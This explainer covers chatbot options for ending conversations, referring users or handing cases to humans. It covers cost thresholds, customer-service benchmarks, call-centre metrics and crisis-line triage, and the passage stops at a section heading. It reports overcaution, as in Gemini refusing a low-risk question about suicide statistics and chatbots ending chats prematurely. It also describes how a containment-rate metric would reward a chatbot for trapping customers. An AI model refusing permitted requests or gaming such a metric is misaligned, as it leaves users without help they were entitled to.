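# Giving chatbots the option to end a conversation or pass it to a human

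## What a chatbot can do besides answering

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn how to continue a conversation from huge collections of text. By default, a chatbot replies to every message, even when it has no good reply. Developers have begun to let chatbots end a conversation, suspend it, point the user to outside help or pass the case to a person. Crisis lines and medical phone services have long made similar choices, and chatbot designers borrow much of their vocabulary from them.

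Suppose a man tells a general-purpose chatbot late on a Wednesday that his landlord is evicting him on Friday. He asks for a letter that will stop the eviction and says he does not know what he will do if it does not work. The chatbot can write a letter, but it cannot ensure that the letter will stop the eviction, and it may have the local law wrong. It also cannot tell from one sentence whether he is worried about where he will sleep, thinking of suicide, or thinking of hurting the landlord.

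A **full answer** would be the letter he asked for, with an assurance that it will work. A **partial answer** gives some of the help and leaves out the rest. For example, the chatbot could write a letter asking for more time and tell him that only a local adviser can say whether Friday's date is lawful. A **clarifying question** delays the reply by a turn. The chatbot could ask whether a court has made an order, or whether he is thinking of killing himself. A **refusal** declines the request but leaves the conversation open, so he can ask for something else.

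A **pause** temporarily stops the conversation, as with a time-out or an enforced break. For example, the tenant might find the message box locked until morning. An **ending** closes the conversation, so he can't send any more messages in it.

The remaining options involve other people. In a **referral**, the chatbot tells the user about outside help, such as a tenants' advice service or a suicide helpline, and leaves it to him to make contact. An **escalation** passes the conversation, or a decision within it, to a human. In a **warm handoff**, a type of escalation, the first helper stays until the next one has taken over. For example, the chatbot asks the user whether it may bring in a counsellor, sends the counsellor a summary so that the user doesn't have to start again, and stays in the chat until the counsellor has replied to him. In a **silent escalation**, the user sees an ordinary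 reply, perhaps even the letter, while a reviewer at the company receives a copy of the exchange.

Real products combine these options. A **hard stop** replaces the reply with a fixed crisis message, so the tenant would get a helpline number and no letter. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, uses the term for an abrupt ending with a crisis referral attached. A product can also leave the message box open after showing the fixed message, which makes the hard stop a refusal plus a referral.

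### Who triggers a move and who receives the case

The table sets out how each move typically works. Designs vary, most of all in what sets the move off.

| Move | Usual trigger | Who has the case next | Does the user know? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Model | The chatbot | Yes | A later message can correct it, if the user has not yet acted on it |
| Partial answer | Model | The chatbot | Only if the reply mentions the gap | Yes, in the next message |
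| Clarifying question | Model | The chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal | Model or classifier | The chatbot | Yes | Yes, the user can rephrase |
| Pause | Fixed rule or company | No one | Yes | It lapses by itself |
| Ending | Model or classifier | No one | Yes | Not in that chat, though a new one may be open |
| Referral | Model or classifier | The user, who must make contact | Yes | Yes, the user can ignore it |
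| Warm handoff | Model, classifier or user | A counsellor or other helper | Yes | Partly: the user can leave, but the helper has the summary |
| Silent escalation | Classifier | Company reviewers | No | No, once someone has read the chat |

A classifier is a separate program that scores text for signs of, say, suicidal intent. Anthropic runs one on Claude that puts a crisis banner on the screen, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. Fixed rules require no judgement of content. In ChatGPT's version for teenagers, teens and parents can pause the service by setting "Quiet Hours" when it is unavailable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). The same product encourages a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, but the teenager can ignore the reminder and carry on typing.

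The choice of trigger determines what information the move is based on. A score computed from the tenant's last sentence alone would miss the eviction, and a rule based on elapsed time would ignore everything he wrote. The model can use the whole exchange, but a long exchange can also make it less reliable. Saltz and Leibowicz note that OpenAI found its safeguards weakening as conversations grew longer, which is a reason to keep at least one trigger outside the model.

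Who initiates the ending also seems to matter to users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how relationships with AI companions end, found that people who chose to leave dwelt on it less and reached closure more often. Those whom the platform or the AI cut off often got stuck trying to repair the loss. Some of that difference must exist because people who chose to leave were readier to go.

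How much an escalation helps depends on the person who receives it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes sending the chats of users who plan to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who may ban accounts and may alert the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At that time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. These reviewers enforce rules and might protect the landlord, but OpenAI does not describe talking to the tenant as part of their job. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays them as a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to search.

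A chatbot can also refer a case to someone close to the user. OpenAI sends safety notifications to the parents of teenage users and has launched a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, though *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) warns that someone in crisis may find it hard to set up. General-purpose chatbots have mostly lacked a warm handoff. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz surveyed the field and knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to direct human support. One obstacle is the number of cases. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of weekly users express suicidal planning or intent. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) sets that figure beside ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in July 2025, which comes to about a million people a week. Another obstacle is that some users would rather talk to the AI than to a human, as Partnership on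 AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* points out.

Deciding whether to tell the user is difficult. A warning could tip off a man who plans to attack his landlord, but secrecy also does harm, including to people who are never reported. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how the fear of **active rescue**, an involuntary emergency intervention such as sending police or an ambulance, keeps people from admitting to a crisis. Users who suspect that strangers may read their chats have a similar reason to keep quiet.

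The harder an action is to undo, the more evidence the chatbot should need before taking it. If it asks the tenant an unnecessary question about suicide, he says no and gets his letter a minute later, but nobody can undo an unnecessary police visit.

### Three reasons for building an exit

The most obvious reason to end a conversation or pass it to a human is to protect the user or other people. **Imminent risk** is a judgement that someone is likely to come to serious harm soon unless somebody acts, and a chatbot can do very little itself. If the tenant is in that state, he needs a person who can stay with him or send help. Ending the conversation can also protect people when the conversation itself adds to the danger. OpenAI's plan of October 2026, under which ChatGPT can automatically end chats that show a user fixating on violence, is an example, as is the threat to pause an account after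 several such endings.

Another reason to hand over is to limit errors the chatbot cannot fix, even when the user is in no distress. A wrong statement about a court deadline could make the tenant lose his home, and the chatbot could not undo that. It also often lacks the most important fact. Saltz and Leibowicz write that past suicide attempts and self-injury are the most reliable signs of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to that history. Handing over makes sense when the system is likely enough to be wrong. The **escalation threshold** is the probability of being right below which a system should hand over instead of acting. **Calibration** is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. With a threshold of 90%, a system that estimates an 80% chance of being right should hand over. But if it reports 95% on cases where it is right only 70% of the time,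 it will keep cases it should pass on.

The last reason is the possibility that the model has welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) gives this as the main reason for Claude's ending feature, although the company says it is highly uncertain whether models have any moral status. If a way out of abusive chats barely affects users, even a small chance that it spares the model something bad may justify it. Researchers use the word **bail** for a model's choice to leave a conversation when it has a way to do so.

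These reasons can conflict in the same chat. If the tenant became abusive while in despair, the model's possible welfare would be a reason to end the conversation, but his safety would be a reason to keep it open. Anthropic resolves this conflict in the user's favour by directing Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk. Ending the chat would also have little effect on the landlord if he could immediately open a new one, as Claude's users can.

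### Staying too long and leaving too soon

A chatbot with all these options can still err by continuing a conversation when a human was needed, or by leaving it when an answer would have helped.

If the tenant was thinking of suicide, the chatbot is wrong to simply continue the conversation by writing him an excellent letter and ignoring his last sentence. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. If this is right, the weakness is in how chatbots choose what to do after they detect distress, and a better detector would not fix it.

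The chatbot is wrong to end the conversation if the man was only worried about where to put his furniture, because he then gets a helpline number instead of a letter with two days to go. *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating chatbot users, lists "premature wrap-up" as a chatbot failure, in which the program moves to end the session although the user clearly wants to continue, is in mid-sentence or has just shared something painful. Refusals can fail in the same way. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a test in which Gemini refused to say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, a question clinicians had rated in the lowest risk category.

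In medicine, **under-triage** means sending someone to less urgent help than they need, and **over-triage** means sending them to more urgent help. A chatbot under-triages if it continues a conversation that needed a human, but leaving too soon can be either mistake. Sending police to a man who wanted a letter would be over-triage. If he is suicidal, closing the chat without a referral would be under-triage, because it leaves him with less help than before. Closing the chat is therefore riskier than it may look to the company.

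Ni and Yang argue that abruptly refusing to continue a conversation can cause "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm", which is distress from the safety measure itself, on top of whatever triggered it. Someone who has just confided in a chatbot may take the sudden stop as rejection, feel ashamed and be slower to seek help again, from software or from people. Ni and Yang compare this to psychotherapy, where breaking off treatment without a transition counts as abandonment and breaches professional ethics. The evidence is thin so far. Their paper is conceptual and draws on counselling theory and users' accounts, including one anonymised social media post, and they call for studies to test the claim. They also grant that a chatbot is not a therapist, because it lacks shared goals with the user, informed consent and professional accountability. That concession weakens the case that a chatbot owes its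 users what a therapist owes a patient. It weakens the claim about harm less, because whether people feel dropped depends mostly on what they had come to expect.

Saltz and Leibowicz also hold that cutting off a user in crisis may itself be a harm, and point out that for some people the chatbot is the only help available at that moment. In one study they cite, the openly available model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further talk as the user showed more signs of suicide risk, which suggests that chatbots can also pull back at a bad time.

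A chatbot may still limit a conversation. Ni and Yang observe that a clinician who restricts a patient's freedom in a crisis does not abandon the patient, because the clinician explains the restriction and maintains the relationship. They propose that chatbots do the same by acknowledging the user's distress, saying plainly which rule applies, offering two to four safe options and helping the user take the next step. Nobody has yet shown that this procedure works better than a hard stop. Keeping the chat open is also risky, because a model that agrees too readily may confirm a hopeless user's worst thoughts.

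## When handing over costs less than answering

A wrong answer can harm the user, while a handover takes up a person's time and keeps the user waiting. If a chatbot's designers can measure both downsides on one scale, they can set the threshold for handing over with a short calculation.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the tenant asks whether he has to leave on Friday, and the chatbot's answer would be right with probability p. A wrong answer costs c_w, and a handover costs c_l, which is mostly labour. A right answer costs nothing.

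If the chatbot answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Handing over costs c_l whatever p is. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 4, a handover costs 1, and a correct answer costs nothing. The chatbot should then answer only if p, its probability of being right, is above a threshold of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. At p = 0.7, answering costs 1.2 on average, which is more than a handover, so the chatbot should hand over. At p = 0.8, answering costs 0.8 on average, so it should answer. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.5 if an error costs twice as much as a handover, and 0.98 if an error costs fifty times as much.

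*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states this as a theorem about language models that act for people. If a model's estimates of its own accuracy are perfectly calibrated, 1 − c_l/c_w is the unique threshold that minimises expected cost. Strictly, it is unique only if some cases fall near it. If no case had a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, every threshold in that range would give the same expected cost.

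The second theorem is that expected cost grows with the size of a constant bias in the model's confidence, in either direction. Suppose the model overstates its chance of being right, p, by a constant μ. It then hands over when p + μ is below the threshold, which is equivalent to using p itself with a threshold lower by μ. If the model is underconfident, μ is negative and the effective threshold rises.

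In the example, a model that is overconfident by 0.1 behaves as if the threshold were 0.65. It answers a case with p = 0.7 at an average cost of 1.2, when a handover would have cost 1. A model that is underconfident by 0.1 hands over a case with p = 0.8 at a cost of 1, when answering would have cost 0.8 on average. Small biases add little cost because they change only decisions where the two options cost nearly the same. If cases are spread evenly around the threshold, doubling the bias quadruples the extra cost.

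The theorem covers only a bias that is the same on every case. A model can also be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. One model in the experiments was underconfident on loan applications and overconfident on spotting abusive comments. The average bias of such a model may be close to zero, but no single shift of the threshold will correct both errors.

### From rejecting a case to choosing who decides it

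The rule is much older than chatbots. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. Chow gave the machine a **reject option**, which let it decline to classify a character instead of guessing. The formula above gives the best policy, which is to reject a character whenever its most likely reading has a probability below one minus the ratio of the cost of rejection to the cost of an error.

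Chow's rule gives every rejection the same fixed penalty, whatever happens next. Research on **learning to defer** also models the person who receives the case. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained a system to either decide a case or pass it on, taking into account the next decision-maker's accuracy and bias. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag derived a training objective that leads, with enough data, to the best deferral rule. When asking the expert carries no penalty, that rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right about the case.

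Whether a chatbot should hand over a question depends partly on how well the person on duty can answer it. A question that the chatbot finds hard may be even harder for that person, and then passing it on makes things worse. For example, a tenants' adviser may know the local court well but be no better than the chatbot at reading a contract in Portuguese.

### When the human is wrong or the user never gets there

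The basic formula leaves out two ways a handover can fail. The first is human error. If the person gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, a handover costs 1 for the labour plus 0.1 × 4 for the errors, which is 1.4. The threshold falls from 0.75 to 1 − 1.4/4 = 0.65.

The other failure, specific to referrals, is that users may never contact the human. Suppose that only 30% do, at a cost of 1.4 each as before, and that the rest get no help, at a cost of 4 each. The average cost is 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.22, and the threshold falls to about 0.2. A chatbot with only a one-in-four chance of being right should then answer if its only other choice is to give out the phone number.

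In general, if a share u of users reach the human, the human errs with probability e, and going without help costs c_0, a handover costs

u × (c_l + e × c_w) + (1 − u) × c_0,

and the threshold is one minus that figure divided by c_w. The table gives some values for c_w = 4 and c_l = 1. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Human error | Users who reach the human | Cost of no help | Cost of handing over | Threshold |
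|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | – | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10% | All | – | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 90% | 4 | 1.66 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 30% | 4 | 3.22 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 30% | 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 |

So a handover that few people take up is a weak substitute for an answer. A company that replaces its chatbot's answers with a helpline number may count each handover as a safe outcome, but most users in this example got nothing. Raising uptake from 30% to 90%, as a warm handoff might, moves the threshold from 0.2 to 0.59 even if the chatbot and the helpline stay the same.

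The low threshold also depends on the assumption that no help is as bad as wrong help. The last row shows the threshold if no help is only half as bad. If a wrong answer could be catastrophic, say five times as bad as no help (20 against 4), the threshold rises to about 0.8 even at 30% uptake. Poor uptake is therefore a much weaker reason to answer when a mistake could kill someone than when the question is an ordinary one about rent or refunds.

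### Adding a partial answer

The chatbot can often give a partial answer, such as the tenant's letter asking for more time. The discussion so far has considered only a whole answer or none.

Suppose the partial answer leaves half the user's problem unsolved, at a cost of 2, and has a 5% chance of containing an error that costs 4. Its expected cost is 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.2. Suppose also that the chatbot's full answer has a 40% chance of being right, and that uptake is still 30% and human error still 10%. Anyone who reaches the human is assumed to end up equally well off, whatever the chatbot told them first.

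| Action | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Referral alone | 3.22 |
| Full answer alone | 2.40 |
| Partial answer alone | 2.20 |
| Full answer with a referral | 2.10 |
| Partial answer with a referral | 1.96 |

A partial answer with a referral works best here because the referral helps the people who follow it up, and the partial answer helps everyone else. With these numbers, it remains the best choice as long as the full answer has less than a 45% chance of being right. From 45% to 65%, the chatbot should give the full answer with the referral, and above 65% it should give the full answer alone.

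The threshold is 65%, the same as for a handover that everyone takes up, because people who ignore a referral attached to an answer lose nothing. Low uptake is a strong argument against replacing an answer with a referral, but not against adding one.

Ending a conversation or passing it to a human is sometimes better than giving part of an answer, for example when the partial answer would itself do harm. If a tenant wanted to attack his landlord and asked about the landlord's daily routine, even half an answer would help him do it. A partial answer can also harm a tenant who has no bad intentions, as when a letter asking for more time to pay admits a debt he could have disputed.

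A partial answer can also give false reassurance. A polished letter looks like a solution, so the tenant may stop worrying about Friday even though nothing has changed. The partial answer then does more harm than the designers assumed, and may do more harm than no answer, since without the letter the tenant would at least have kept looking for help.

Lastly, a partial answer can delay human help. Suppose that 90% of users would accept a transfer if the chatbot offered it at once, for an average cost of 1.66. If the chatbot first gives a page of partial advice, some users may put off the transfer. If only 50% then accept it, the average cost rises to 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.8, so users are worse off even though the advice was useful. This matters most in an emergency, when good help is close and a few minutes can change the outcome. In slower cases, the chatbot can avoid most of the problem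 by putting the referral before the partial answer.

### When there are too few people to hand over to

The formula treats c_l as fixed, but staff can handle only a limited number of cases. Suppose one adviser can handle ten cases an hour and eight arrive each hour. By the standard formula for a single queue with random arrivals, a user spends on average 1/(10 − 8) of an hour, or 30 minutes, waiting and being served. This rises to one hour with nine arrivals an hour and two hours with nine and a half.

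Most of this delay falls on other people. At eight cases an hour, one extra case adds about two and a half hours to everyone's combined time, and only half an hour of that is the newcomer's own. A chatbot that passes on a question it could have answered therefore makes the next person in trouble wait longer. If the queue raises the true cost of a handover from 1 to 2, the threshold for a user who would certainly go through falls from 0.65 to 0.4.

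The confidence level below which the chatbot hands over should fall at busy times and rise at quiet ones, so it can't be fixed, and the chatbot would need data on the length of the queue. When there are too few staff to take every case, their time should go to the cases that gain most from it, which may not be the ones the chatbot is least sure about. Suppose the chatbot has a 30% chance of answering a billing question correctly, and an error would cost 4. It has a 60% chance of being right about a court deadline, where an error would cost 20. After subtracting the costs of labour and human error, a handover saves 1.4 on the billing question and 5 on the deadline, so the deadline should go first.

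### Transfers in customer service

Customer service suits this kind of calculation because a company can count many of the costs, such as staff time, mistaken refunds and repeat calls. It also has a widely used public test, *τ-bench* or tau-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a shop and an airline. In each task, one language model plays a customer with a goal. The model being tested plays the agent, which has to follow a written policy while using software tools to look up and change orders or bookings.

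One of the tools transfers the customer to a human. Under the policies, the agent should use it "if and only if" the agent's own actions cannot handle the request, and should deny requests that break the rules. For example, the agent cannot cancel a trip that the customer has already partly flown, so it should transfer. Under the policy, even a human agent cannot change the number of passengers on a booking, so the agent should refuse that request rather than make the customer wait for a human to refuse it.

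This rule is based on what the agent is allowed to do and doesn't account for how sure it is. An agent that is 60% confident that a ticket qualifies for a refund has no instruction to hand over, although handing over would be the better choice under the example costs above. The policy works well if the agent reads it correctly, but agents in 2024 often misread it. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

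Yao and colleagues also measured how often an agent succeeds at the same task on every one of several attempts. In the shop, GPT-4o's chance of succeeding eight times out of eight was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, it would have been about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore reliable on some tasks and poor on others. Selective handovers are useful in that situation, provided that the agent can tell which tasks are which.

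Scores have risen a great deal since then. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the test into Japanese and re-ran the English version with corrected scoring. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 87% of the airline tasks, 81% of the shop tasks and 85% of the newer telecom tasks. In Japanese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 91%, 85% and 99%. Some of the remaining failures in English were due to flaws in the test, since about a tenth of the original airline and shop tasks had no solution or had a "right" answer that depended on chance.

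Handovers make sense more often on harder versions of the test, because agents fail more of the tasks. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the test, released tau3-bench, in which agents also have to search large collections of company documents or hold live voice conversations. Going by Sierra's figures, the best agents complete around 37% of the banking tasks. *τ-Voice* (2026) found that voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% in realistic conditions, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text. At such rates, a company with the costs in the example should transfer most requests, unless its agent can tell which ones it will get right.

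Tau-bench is better at testing whether an agent completes a task than whether it hands over well. The original scoring compares the final state of the database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave any required information. A transfer changes nothing in the database, so on a task where the agent should refuse, a justified refusal, a needless transfer and silence can all earn full marks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also identifies tasks that call for a refusal as the ones where scoring the outcome and scoring the behaviour give different results.

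Later tests look at transfers more directly:

- In some tasks in *τ²-Bench* (2025), which added the telecom setting, a transfer is the expected action. The simulated customer can spoil these tasks by ending the chat as soon as the agent offers a transfer, before the agent has made it.
- *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) counts a transfer as a failure if the agent could have completed or refused the request itself, or if it repeats the transfer in a way that ends or traps the conversation.
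- *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, instructs some simulated callers to decline any transfer, so the agent has to find another way to help.

Customers can also push an agent into a needless handover. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), a customer demands compensation for flights that, according to the airline's records, landed successfully. The agent explains this, the customer angrily insists on a supervisor, and the agent transfers the call. The customer's anger was not evidence that the claim was valid. But some customers want a person for reasons other than accuracy, and a rule that allows transfers only for requests outside the agent's scope doesn't take that into account.

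### Handing over after three tries

A repeated request is better evidence that a handover is needed than an angry one, because it suggests that the earlier replies failed. The customer-service policy in *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) requires a handover once the user has raised the same unresolved request three times, even if the wording changes. A message that adds a new question, condition or piece of information does not count. The agent has to connect the user with a human, so giving out a phone number or a general link is not enough.

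Three can be read as a rough threshold. Suppose an agent can solve 95% of requests, and each attempt at a solvable one works 70% of the time. Its first reply has about a 67% chance of succeeding. Each failure makes it more likely that the request is one of the 5% it cannot solve, so the chance falls to 60% for the second reply and 44% for the third. Suppose also that a transfer costs 1 and a failed reply costs 2, because it wastes time worth 1 and then leads to a transfer anyway. Replying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.5, so the agent should try twice and transfer when the user asks a third time.

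Three requests are too many when the stakes are higher. For a tenant two days from eviction, a failed reply might waste time worth 3, raising the total loss from an error to 4 and the threshold to 0.75. The same agent should then hand over at the first request. A fixed count is easy to explain to customers and staff, but it suits only problems where a wasted reply does little harm.

Even a simple count requires judgement, since someone has to decide whether two differently worded messages make the same request. SCOPE, a method for checking whether an agent followed such a policy, breaks the policy into narrow questions for a small language model and uses ordinary code to combine the answers. On a test where guessing would be right about half the time, a small OpenAI model judged 56% of the conversations correctly when given the whole policy at once and 82% with SCOPE. Google's Gemini 3.5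 Flash improved from 69% to 95%.

### Setting a reliability target

Many companies would struggle to put a price on a wrong answer. Chatrath and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the share of cases that must come out right and then looking for the cheapest way to reach it. The system finishes each case and states its confidence. If the confidence is at or above a threshold, the company accepts the result, and otherwise a person reviews it. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

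(share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × accuracy of the reviewers).

Among the thresholds that reach the target, the company picks the one that sends the fewest cases to review.

The study tested this on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. It compared 16 AI systems, setting each one's threshold on half of the cases and then testing it on the other half. This is clinical auditing, where a case can wait for a reviewer, and the method does not model a queue.

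GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, about a third more than Sonnet 5's 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The difference in human work would not have been visible from the accuracy scores alone.

Confidence scores can also be too coarse to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores took only five different values across all its cases, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to human review.

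The result assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which the study did not measure. No threshold could raise the combined reliability above 90%, because the accepted cases were always less reliable than the reviewed ones. Even to reach a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the cases sent to review may be harder than average, so reviewers who are right 90% of the time in general may do worse on them.

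### Why counting contained calls rewards trapping the customer

Call centres often track a **containment rate**, the share of contacts that end without reaching a member of staff. It is easy to measure and closely related to wage costs, but it counts contacts the same way whether the problem was solved or abandoned.

In a hypothetical example using the costs above, two agents each serve 100 customers. The first transfers 40 customers and helps 55 of the other 60. Its transfers cost 40 × 1.4 = 56 and its five failures cost 20, for a total of 76. The second agent hides the transfer option, so it transfers only five customers. It helps 65 of the other 95 and leaves 30 without an answer. Its transfers cost 7 and its failures cost 120, for a total of 127. The second agent ranks higher on containment rate, at 95% against 60%, even though its total cost is higher.

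A containment rate penalizes every handover but not wrong answers, which amounts to setting c_w to zero. The expected cost of answering, (1 − p) × c_w, is then zero however small p is, so by this measure the agent should never hand over. A chatbot trained or tuned on it would learn to ask customers to rephrase, send them back to the menu or keep them talking until they gave up. This would hurt customers, and the company would notice only later, through complaints and lost business.

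The opposite mistake is to count only the chatbot's errors. Handovers then carry no penalty, so the threshold rises to 1 and the best policy is to transfer everyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro's threshold had this effect in the clinical audit.

A better measure would count a contact as contained only if the customer does not come back with the same problem within, say, a week, and would deduct the cost of staff time for each transfer. The company could also run a check like SCOPE's on its transcripts and record a failure whenever a customer made the same unresolved request three times without reaching a person.

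## How crisis lines rank urgency and involve emergency services

Crisis lines are phone, text and chat services for people in acute distress. Their counsellors decide many times a shift whether to keep talking, close the conversation or bring in somebody else. The larger lines have written rules for these decisions, and two American services publish a lot about their rules. Crisis Text Line is a nonprofit whose trained volunteers answer text messages. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a national network of more than 200 local centres that people can call, text or message online. Vibrant, a nonprofit, runs the network for the federal government. The network has received more than 25 million contacts since July 2022, according to Open Minds' *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health* (2026).

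### From the first text to a safety plan

Suppose the tenant sends Crisis Text Line the same words he sent the chatbot. An automated message asks him what is wrong, and software gives him a place in the queue. A volunteer then discusses the eviction with him and, early in the conversation, asks whether he has thought of ending his life. Crisis Text Line (2020) explained that its volunteers always ask because its data showed that the question does not make people more suicidal.

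If the texter says yes, the volunteer asks whether he has a plan, has the means to carry it out and expects to act within the next day or two. The organisation classes a texter who answers yes to every question as at imminent risk.

Even then, the volunteer first tries to agree a **safety plan** with him, a short plan for getting through the crisis that may cover whom he will call tonight, what has helped him before and how he can make his surroundings safer. If he can't plan for his own safety, a supervisor may ask the emergency services to check on him, according to Crisis Text Line's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The supervisors are staff, and most have a master's degree in a field such as social work. Crisis Text Line's founder, Nancy Lublin, said in Mack Institute's *This Nonprofit Is Using AI to Power 24/7 Counseling* that supervisors watch every conversation live and decide whether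 to call 911, the American emergency number. The volunteer keeps texting in the meantime.

Few conversations need the emergency services. According to Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), about 200 in every 1,000 involve some suicidal thoughts and 30 involve imminent risk. In 21 of those 30, the volunteer and texter reduce the risk during the conversation, which leaves about nine that need the emergency services. These figures are rough. The 2020 account put rescues at 0.82% of conversations, but its breakdown of the imminent-risk cases implied about half that.

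### Ranking the queue

When more people write in than counsellors can answer, the order of the queue matters. In 2020, the Lifeline answered only about 30% of its chats and 56% of its texts. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (2023) reports that many chat services answer messages in order of arrival, so an urgent message can wait behind several less urgent ones. Lublin compared her service to a hospital emergency room, where a heart attack is treated before a sprained ankle.

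When Crisis Text Line started in 2013, it ranked texters using a list of 50 words, including "die" and "suicide", that its staff had chosen mostly by instinct. Texters who used any of these words in their opening messages went to the top of the queue. The list raised false alarms over people who wrote that they were not suicidal, and it missed people who used other words to describe what they were about to do. It would probably have missed the tenant, who wrote only that he did not know what he would do.

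The replacement, which Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* described in July 2017, used statistics on sequences of words. After each conversation, counsellors rated the texter's risk in a survey. The developers then compared those ratings with the texter's first few messages, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ [P(phrase and high risk) / (P(phrase) × P(high risk))].

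PMI is zero if a phrase is unrelated to risk. If 3% of all conversations are high-risk but 12% of those containing a certain phrase are, the ratio is 4 and the PMI, its base-2 logarithm, is 2. Because the system scored phrases as well as single words, it could treat "died" differently when a texter was mourning a friend.

On more than 45,000 new conversations, the organisation reported 90.2% accuracy, 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and a 13% lower miss rate. The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks, because if 3% of those conversations were high-risk, a program that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate. The other two figures are more useful, but without the word list's rates it's impossible to tell how many people the system still missed. Most of the gain was in false alarms, which also matter because each one delays somebody else in the queue.

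These figures are historical and come from the organisation itself. By the time of Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, written after December 2017, a group of neural networks had taken over and identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations. One unexpected signal was a mention of the military. Lublin said a text containing one was twice as likely to end in a 911 call as a text that stated a wish to die outright. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023), which studied a different text line, also favoured a neural model, finding that it missed fewer at-risk clients than a model based on word frequencies.

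Little is public about Crisis Text Line's current system. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that automated processes may help order the queue by urgency, but gives no method or error rate. If the 86% still held, about four of the 30 texters at imminent risk in every 1,000 would start in the ordinary queue. They would usually wait a few minutes, and then a volunteer would ask them about suicide anyway. The software sets only the order of the queue, so a person can soon correct its mistakes. The risk is greatest between midnight and 4 a.m., when Crisis Text Line sees the most texters at imminent risk and the wait can be longer.

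### What counsellors ask

988 Lifeline counsellors must ask everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide* recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages in a chat. Counsellors need to know early whether an attempt has already begun, because it may not be safe to keep talking without getting help.

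Someone who reports suicidal thoughts gets a fuller assessment of four things: desire, intent, capability and buffers (whatever might hold the person back). For example, a tenant might want to die but have no plan, and might have a brother who has offered him a place to stay. The counsellor is supposed to learn this by listening, and to ask about anything the person hasn't mentioned.

Other services use the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which ranks suicidal thoughts and acts by seriousness. The short version starts with questions about whether the person has wished to be dead and whether they have thought of killing themselves. People who answer yes to the second question then answer others about method, intention and a worked-out plan. Everyone also answers a question about past suicidal behaviour, and a recent act raises the risk level. The short version has no questions about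 buffers, so two people with the same thoughts get the same result even if only one of them is alone.

Question, Persuade, Refer is a short course that teaches people who are not clinicians, such as teachers and clergy, to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and connect them with a person who can give it. Learners don't have to sort people into risk levels, so the method is a closer model for a general-purpose chatbot than a clinical scale, which assumes that somebody trained will act on the score.

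### When the Lifeline sends help without consent

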